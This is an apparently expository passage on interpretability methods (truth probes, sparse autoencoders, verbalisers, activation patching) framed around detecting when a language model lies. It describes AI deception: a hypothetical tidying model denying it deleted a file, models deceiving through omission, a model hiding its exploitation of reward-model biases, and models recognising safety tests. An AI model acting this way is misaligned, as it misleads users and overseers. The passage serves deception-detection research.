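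Trained networks sometimes do better than randomised ones. When the researchers probed BERT for parts of speech, its middle layers significantly outperformed those of random copies. They also probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places, keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the word vectors, so the choice of what to randomise determines what the test measures.

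The researcher's direction d might well fail such a test. Her instructions to lie and to be honest contained different words, and a random network would carry traces of those words into later activations. She could lessen the problem by using the same wording in both kinds of conversation and making something else determine whether the answer is a lie.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Research on truth probes shows how hard it is to make the labels match the property the probe is meant to detect. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. For example, a false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely than a true one to be followed by a statement that it is a misconception. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities,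 animals and companies. They then trained a small neural network as a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

Average accuracy was 71 to 83 per cent, depending on the model. Asking one of the models directly, with a few examples, gave only 54 per cent, as did training the same classifier on BERT's activations. The probe therefore seemed to detect something beyond the words themselves that held across topics.

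In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a larger model and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that labelled 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts correctly got only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones right, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18 per cent, so these probes were partly sensitive to it. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They took this as evidence that the probes had learned a feature that merely correlated with truth.

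Marks and Tegmark suggested that such a feature might be how closely the names in a sentence are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are as closely associated in "Beijing is in China", which is true, as in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can use association instead of truth. If the training data also include negated sentences, association no longer predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites made probes generalise better. In their two larger models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

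They also tested whether the probes merely detected probable text. In negated sentences, the more probable ending is often the false one. For example, a model completes "The city of Paris is not in" with "France". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling whether such sentences were true, so the truth probes must have used something other than probability.

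Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on ordinary statements finds a mixture of the two. Suppose that it finds t_G + t_P, and that the two directions are perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 3:

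| Statement | a − μ | Score along t_G + t_P | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | t_G + t_P | 4 + 9 = 13 | True |
| Bhopal is in Peru | −t_G − t_P | −4 − 9 = −13 | False |
| Bhopal is not in Peru | t_G − t_P | 4 − 9 = −5 | False |
| Bhopal is not in India | −t_G + t_P | −4 + 9 = 5 | True |

Whenever t_P is longer than t_G, the probe gets every ordinary statement right and every negated one wrong. If the training data contains equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, t_P cancels out, so the average true activation is μ + t_G and the average false one is μ − t_G.

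This arithmetic may also explain why adding negated sentences helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. Their 550 negated sentences were about 3 per cent of the training data, so in a probe built from averages, t_P would have kept about 93 per cent of its weight. Their probe was a small neural network, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in several models. Their classifier was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements and 95 per cent accurate at detecting lies a model told in more realistic scenarios. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the method as an algorithm in which a second, much smaller logistic regression combines an activation's score for truth with its score for negation.

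These replies accept that the original probes had not isolated truth, but they weaken the case that no probe could. Negation was easy to deal with once someone had thought of it, because inserting "not" reverses the label. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify. That would take widely disbelieved statements that the model knows are true.

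### Directions that change during a conversation

A probe that works on single sentences may still fail in a long conversation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that preceding text affects the output of truth probes, as it should when the text is relevant, but that irrelevant text often affects it too.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They used yes-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", pairing each question with both answers in turn. When they then told the model that it was opposite day and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too, and it classified false answers as factual. The probe may have been detecting which answer was appropriate, which is normally the factual one.

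To rule this out, they trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. They measured its performance by the margin, which is the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's score, summed over all questions. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1.5, the question adds −2.5, and the probe gets the question wrong.

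The researchers then ran the model on an existing conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, and on another in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 86 to 36 per cent on the questions about consciousness but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions.

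The direction may still represent what the model takes to be true, and the conversation may have changed what that is. Or the direction may represent what the character the model is playing would treat as true. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. When they had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores flipped with each change of speaker, which would be odd if they reflected the model's own beliefs. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as having the model take part in one. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect, which is mildly reassuring about the story of the lying clerk in the project folder, although the probe in this study was for factuality, not lying.

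The study covered only a few conversations, and asking the questions may have changed the model's role. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in one with 4 billion, so it may be stronger in larger models.

Someone using a truth probe on a long conversation could check it by adding questions with known answers at several points. But general knowledge questions would not have revealed the problem here, because the probe still worked on those. In the missing-file case, the test questions should be about the folder and what the model did there, such as whether it moved a file that the log shows it moved.

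### Truth probes as lie detectors in 2026

Even a perfect truth probe would not detect every deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive without stating anything false. For example, the tidying model could reply "A clean-up script ran this morning" and leave out that it had started the script, and a probe would correctly label that statement true.

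Probes for lying also depend on where the examples of lies came from. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes and two other detectors. When prompts led models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But both probes were much less accurate on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The researcher's direction d, which also comes from instructed lies, may have the same weakness.

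## Reading activations without labels: learned features and verbal descriptions

A probe can only detect a property that someone thought to label. The researcher with the missing file labelled answers as honest or dishonest, so she can't use her direction d to find out that the model was mainly representing something else, such as the employee's anger. Other methods start from unlabelled activations. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into a few learned features, which people then name. Newer methods train a language model to describe an activation in sentences. Neither method needs labelled examples of lying, but the researcher still has to assume that the name or description matches what the model represents.

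### Superposition

Many of the numbers in an activation respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't interpret every number on its own. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has numbers by using almost perpendicular directions.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the model uses three directions spread evenly around a circle: (1, 0) for deletion, (−0.5, 0.87) for money and (−0.5, −0.87) for weather. A text about deletion alone has the activation (1, 0), which scores 1 for deletion and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only deletion. The same works for money and weather, so two numbers can represent three features if only one is present at a time. But if all three are present, their directions add to (0, 0), which is also the activation when none is present. Superposition therefore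 depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once.

Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues in which single neurons responded to unrelated things even though the network had enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few learned directions. It first computes a list of feature values f, usually much longer than x, and then uses f to build a reconstruction x̂:

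f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the simplest version, σ sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature, and these directions together make up the dictionary. The reconstruction adds up the directions, each multiplied by its feature value, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, for example the sum of the feature values, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reconstruct the same activation in countless ways, many of them using hundreds of features.

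Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of features for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). In a dictionary with 49,152 features, an average of about 42 were active on each token.

The features come without names. To label one, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. If the passages include "I never removed it" and "no files were deleted", the label might be "denial of deletion". The label is a guess based on passages that activate the feature, so researchers need to check it on new passages, including some that should not activate the feature.

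Training without labels still involves assumptions about the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that using a sparse autoencoder commits the user to the theory that features are sparse and lie along directions. Some sparse autoencoders keep only the most strongly active features, so using them also means assuming that weakly active features are rarely important.

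### Two dictionaries for the same activations

In another invented example, a model's activations record whether a sentence is a denial or an admission, and whether it is about deleting or copying a file. One dictionary has separate directions for denial (1, 0), admission (−1, 0), deletion (0, 1) and copying (0, −1). Another has a direction of length 1 for each of the four combinations, such as (0.71, 0.71) for denial of deletion.

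| Sentence | Activation | Separate features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did not delete the file | (1, 1) | 1 × denial + 1 × deletion | 1.41 × denial of deletion |
| I deleted the file | (−1, 1) | 1 × admission + 1 × deletion | 1.41 × admission of deletion |
| I did not copy the file | (1, −1) | 1 × denial + 1 × copying | 1.41 × denial of copying |
| I copied the file | (−1, −1) | 1 × admission + 1 × copying | 1.41 × admission of copying |

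Both dictionaries have four features and reconstruct every activation perfectly. But the feature values for each sentence add up to 2 with separate features and only 1.41 with combined ones, so the sparsity penalty favours the combined dictionary. This would happen even if the model computed denial and deletion separately and never used the combination as a unit.

Leask and colleagues describe a similar case with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary needs one active feature per object instead of two.

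### Four assumptions behind a feature's label

Someone who says "this feature is the model's concept of denial" relies on four assumptions:

- The dictionary contains the units that the model itself uses.
- The features are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into simpler ones.
- The feature has a single meaning, which the label captures.
- The dictionary isn't missing any feature that matters to the claim.

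Leask and colleagues tested whether a smaller dictionary was missing features by adding features to it from a larger one. If an added feature reduces the reconstruction error, it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error grows, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut they treated a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.

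By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, or 43 per cent, had no counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of these 657 features responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The error kept falling as Leask and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, reaching 1.14 with 98,304 features, so even their largest dictionary was incomplete. A researcher who finds no feature for lying therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent lying.

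Larger dictionaries also split features. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. To test whether a large dictionary's features could be broken down further, they trained another sparse autoencoder on its 49,152 directions. The new autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as "science and scientists", "famous people", "German" and "words starting with a capital E". A language model given only the labels of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

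These parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein direction may lie outside them. The second autoencoder also has its own sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues show that many features can be split into parts that make sense to people. This undermines the claim that the features are atomic, but does not establish that the model builds "Einstein" from these parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether any unique and complete set of atomic units exists.

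The assumption that a feature has a single meaning can fail in a way that the usual labelling method hides. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but stays inactive on the word "short". The dictionary also has a feature for "short", whose direction has absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. Training favours this arrangement because it penalises activating two features more than activating one. Someone who looks only at the passages where "starts with S" is active won't see the gap. Researchers can find it by training a linear probe for words that start with S and looking for words where the probe responds but the feature doesn't. A "lying" feature could have similar gaps, for instance if a separate feature covers lies about deleted files.

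There is also little reason to assume that a dictionary contains the model's own units. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data with different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common features with a clear meaning are usually stable, and rare ones vary most, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare behaviour such as deception.

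In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated labelling method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. As with probes on random networks, some of these features may only reflect patterns in the text, so a clear label is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

A sparse dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its features. Mathematicians have worked out when this holds, and the true feature directions have to be close to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that substantial overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the directions perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but they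 are the features of an altered model.

### Training a model to describe activations

A feature's label is only a few words long, and a dictionary contains thousands of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Its system, developed at Anthropic, has two language models, both initialised from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor estimates the activation from those paragraphs alone.

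Training has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and writes down what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut.
2. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations at the cuts, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor continues to learn from the new descriptions.

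Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructor's error is 30 per cent of what it would be if it always guessed the mean.

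The bridging assumption is that a text from which another model can rebuild an activation also describes what the activation represents. The reward doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't depend on whether the text is true or even readable. The verbaliser could have learned to encode information in its choice of words. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

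The descriptions still contained many false claims, and further training didn't make these less common. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

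Claims about a passage can be checked by reading it, but claims about what the model suspects or intends are harder to check and may be wrong at a different rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

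In a case similar to the denial about the missing file, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis found that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied mainly on that result. This supports their account of where the answer came from, but is weaker evidence on whether the word "deception" was accurate.

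### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of recognition that the model didn't put into words. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 activation descriptions referred to the situation as a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, they flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

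These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If one description in a thousand mentioned testing by accident, the measure would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts with 50 independent descriptions and 39 per cent of those with 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

They also changed conditions that should affect whether the model suspects a test. When they rewrote the questions to sound more like requests from real users, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. When they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction for being tested, the rate rose or fell accordingly.

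Neither result fully settles whether the verbaliser is reporting the model's suspicion that it is being tested or only describing the text. Making a chemistry question less like an exam also removes exam-like wording, which the activations would encode whether or not the model concluded anything from it. Pushing activations along a direction for being tested shows that the verbaliser responds to that direction, but not that the model was using it beforehand.

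### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge. If an activation encodes the name of a country, the verbaliser can add the country's currency to its description, even if the model under study never represented the currency.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods of describing activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training, while LIT trains the describing model to answer questions about activations. The test used six kinds of question from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64 per cent correctly and Patchscopes 38 per cent. The same model scored 64 per cent when it saw only the original text. Success on these questions therefore doesn't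 establish that the describing model learned anything from the activations that it couldn't have got from the text.

Li and colleagues then trained the model under study on facts that the describing model lacked, using biographies of invented people that included their countries, favourite foods and favourite sports. When these details fitted stereotypes about the names, the describing model could often guess them. When the researchers shuffled the details, its answers matched the stereotypes more closely than they matched what the model under study had learned. With invented names and invented details, both methods scored zero.

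The activations did contain the information, however. In a version with up to ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was correct 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Both description methods still scored zero, even though Li and colleagues had taught LIT's describing model about the invented world too. The describing model's reliance on its own knowledge therefore can't fully explain LIT's failure, and LIT may also have been poor at reading unfamiliar information.

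Their results suggest several controls for any method that describes activations:

- Give the describing model the text without the activation. A description is evidence of something more only if it does better than this.
- Teach the model under study a fact that the describing model doesn't know and couldn't guess.
- Train a probe for the same fact, to find out whether the activation contains it.

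For the missing file, the researcher could make two copies of the tidying model. She would train one on documents stating that an unfamiliar command called "sweep" deletes files, and the other on documents stating that it archives them. Then she would run both copies on the same transcript, in which the model uses "sweep" and denies deleting anything, and have the same verbaliser describe each copy's activations at the denial. If the descriptions mention deleting files for the first copy and archiving them for the second, the difference must come from the activations.

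Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not run this control, but one of their experiments is relevant. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose developers had trained it on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it did so. Automated investigators with access to the verbal descriptions could work out the root cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them.

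The verbaliser began as a copy of this model, so it already contained information about the invented study and could have mentioned it without using the activations. But another verbaliser, trained on activations from a later layer, named specific biases and not the reward model. If the descriptions had come only from information already in the verbaliser, the layer should have made little difference. The different descriptions are evidence that the activations contributed, but they don't show how much.

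Findings about whether such tools are useful also conflict. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools that describe activations gave investigators no advantage over reading the transcript in predicting how a model would behave in altered situations. A good description may help investigators find the cause of a model's strange habit without helping them much to predict how the model will behave in altered situations.

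### Do different models learn the same units?

Calling something the model's "concept of deletion" assumes that the model divides up the world roughly as people do. One reason to expect this is the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, that separately trained models' representations become more alike as the models improve. If there is one best way to represent the world for making predictions, people may have found much of it too.

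Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. Weak universality is the claim that models learn similar algorithms, possibly encoded in different ways, and recurring patterns in many models support it. Strong universality is the claim that the representations themselves converge. Its support comes mostly from statistical measures of similarity, and recent studies have found those results fragile. Differences in architecture, training data or the course of training can also cause models to learn different representations.

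Even perfect convergence between models would not determine which dictionary to use. If two models had identical activations for the four sentences about files, the separate features and the combined ones would both fit those activations. Models also learn from much the same text, so they may share habits that come from the text rather than the world. Since people wrote most of that text, these shared habits could still bring the models' concepts closer to ours.

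### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers of science have a related argument for believing in unobservable things such as electrons. According to the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s, the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) extend this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They argue that if the original argument is sound, so is the argument that such systems succeed because they accurately represent important aspects of the world.

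Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to neural networks, which predict new cases so well that their internal structure probably corresponds to real structure in the world. They also apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that these activations work as representations, then the explanation probably describes what the network does.

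A common objection to the no-miracles argument is that it ignores base rates. If true theories are rare, most successful theories could be false ones that succeeded by luck, just as most high scores came from honest denials when lies were rare. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that this objection assumes the theory was picked at random from the whole population, an assumption the no-miracles argument does not allow.

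Her reply is of limited help to someone with a sparse autoencoder. Scientists are impressed when a theory predicts something that nobody used to construct it. An autoencoder reconstructs activations well because it was trained to, so no miracle is needed to explain its success. In the example with the four sentences, a dictionary that doesn't match the model's own units reconstructs the activations perfectly. The argument applies much better to an explanation that predicts the effects of new interventions.

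The application to networks also has problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may memorise some answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts. In a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, a proponent of the AI version raised two doubts about it and offered a new version based on what the speaker called "quasi-representation". Even if a network must represent the world to succeed, it may not use our concepts.

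Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people could never understand "alien concepts". They think interpreting a model requires there to be few of these, which they present as a conjecture without arguing for it. Alien concepts are hard to detect from labels and descriptions, because a person or model asked to name a feature will nearly always suggest something. The name would probably be the nearest familiar idea, and the mismatch would show only when someone used the name to predict which new passages activate the feature.

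## Changing activations to test whether a state is used

A probe or a verbal description can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations that carry it.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Take the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1) again, which scores 2.0 along d.

Ablation tests necessity by removing part of the activation. The researcher subtracts 2.0 × d, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) with a score of 0. She could instead set the score to its average over many texts, because 0 may be an unusual value. If the model then stops lying, the original score was necessary for lying, at least on the texts she tried.

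Patching copies a value from another run of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one activation. This run is the source.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activation at the same place with the saved one. This run is the base.
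3. See how the model continues the sentence.

If it continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the replaced activation was enough to change the answer while the rest of the input stayed the same. Patching is therefore a test of sufficiency. The researcher can also patch along a single direction of length 1, which replaces only the score:

a_new = a_base + (d · a_source − d · a_base) d

With a base of (2, 1) and a source of (4, 2), the scores are 2.0 and 4.0, so the new activation is (2, 1) + 2.0 × d = (3.2, 2.6).

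Steering adds a chosen multiple of d to the activation. For example, adding 3 × d to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4). Steering also tests sufficiency, but because the researcher picks the multiple, the resulting score may be one that no real text would produce.

A direction can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two directions each carry the information that the model deleted the file, and later layers act on either one. Adding either direction could make the model admit the deletion, but removing just one would change nothing.

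### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of these methods involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board.

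In their 2022 paper "Emergent World Representations", Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from the earlier moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but almost all of its predictions were legal. It could have been relying on patterns in the lists of moves or keeping track of the board.

The researchers first trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. A small neural network probe got only about 2 per cent of squares wrong. They then picked a disc, adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the opposite colour, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

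This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. An edit that only damaged the activations would also have changed the predictions, but would be very unlikely to have produced the right set of moves for the new board.

One result was puzzling. Linear probes got about 20 per cent of squares wrong, which suggested that the model didn't encode the board along directions. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the labels were to blame. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. If "mine" scores 1 along some direction and "theirs" scores −1, the scores for a single square are:

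| Disc | Player to move | Whose disc | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | 1 |
| Black | White | Theirs | −1 |
| White | Black | Theirs | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | 1 |

Black and white discs both have an average score of 0, so a linear probe for colour can't use this direction. When the researchers relabelled the discs "mine" and "theirs", linear probes became more than 99 per cent accurate. Adding or subtracting the new directions then changed the predicted moves as intended.

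"Mine or theirs" also suits the task better, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so Li and colleagues were right that the model tracked the board. But a researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that it didn't, because she was looking for the state under the wrong description.

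Othello has exact rules, so the researchers could work out what the model should predict after each edit. The researcher with the missing file has no comparable rule for working out what a model should write after she changes its score for lying.

### Assumptions about the edit

An intervention supports a claim about a state only if the edit does what the researcher thinks it does. She has to assume that the edit:

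- changes only the target state,
- doesn't activate a pathway that the model normally leaves unused,
- isn't compensated for by other parts of the model.

The assumption that only the target changes can fail when two directions aren't perpendicular. In the earlier example, each unit along the topic direction for deletion added 0.1 to the lying score. If both directions have length 1, each unit along the lying direction also adds 0.1 to the topic score, so steering by 20 units raises the topic score by 2. If the model then denies more deletions, the change along the topic direction may be responsible. The researcher could check by adding 2 units along the topic direction alone.

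Ablation is hard to interpret because other parts of a model can compensate for the part that was ablated. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that when an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within an attention step) is ablated, later parts of a language model partly make up for it, by an amount that varies from one input to another (cited in Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*). Suppose one part normally adds 3 to the score for a denial, and a backup adds 2 whenever that part is missing. Ablating the part lowers the score by only 1, which understates its normal effect.

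Interventions can also make a part seem more important than it is. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing probably disturbs other regions that produce the song.

Researchers can check for a backup by disabling both parts together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which brain activity that predicted the animal's next movement recovered quickly after researchers silenced one hemisphere, but didn't recover in time when they silenced both. This showed that either hemisphere could restore the other.

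Published studies rarely set out such assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found none with a section on them, although six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in another 30 papers, but the coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as titles, so they couldn't have found one in the main text.

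### A patch that activates an unused direction

Makelov and colleagues showed how patching can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between two kinds of text, but later layers don't use it. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 for every real text. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0).

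We now patch along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The base has a score of −1/√2 and the source has a score of 1/√2, a difference of √2. The new activation is therefore (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

| What the researcher patches | New activation | Number that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only along (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
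| Only along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the last patch changes the output, and it does so by creating an activation that no real text produces. The first number differs between the texts and the second affects the output, but nothing connects them when the model runs normally. Someone who saw only this patch would conclude that the model encodes the difference along v and uses it.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model usually continues with "Mary". It does this using information about which name came first. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward step in layer 8 contributed little to this task.

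They used a search method that adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. Patching along the direction this method found inside that step narrowed the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names by 46.7 per cent. The average gap is about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Narrowing it by this much would leave the right name about six times as likely.

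The feed-forward step computes 3,072 numbers and then combines them into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it can't affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the gap narrowed by only 13.5 per cent. Patching all 3,072 numbers widened the gap by 8 per cent.

For comparison, they ran the same search on the full activation that layer 8 passes on. This time the patch narrowed the gap by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it. After a similar removal, the patch still narrowed the gap by 127.5 per cent. Patching the whole activation narrowed it by 123.6 per cent. The three results agree, as they should if the model uses the direction.

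The problem also affects attempts to edit facts. Researchers can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by changing the weights in one layer. Makelov and colleagues found that such edits can work by activating an unused pathway, which would explain an earlier finding that the edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

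### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction that describes this variation will usually include some of those dimensions. They regard this as a fact about how networks represent information.

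They also argue that removing the part of a direction that can't affect the output can make a good direction look bad. Their example is a tiny network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is always x, and the signal travels through the third number. Patching along (0, 0, 1) from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that gives only 1.8, so the direction fails the test.

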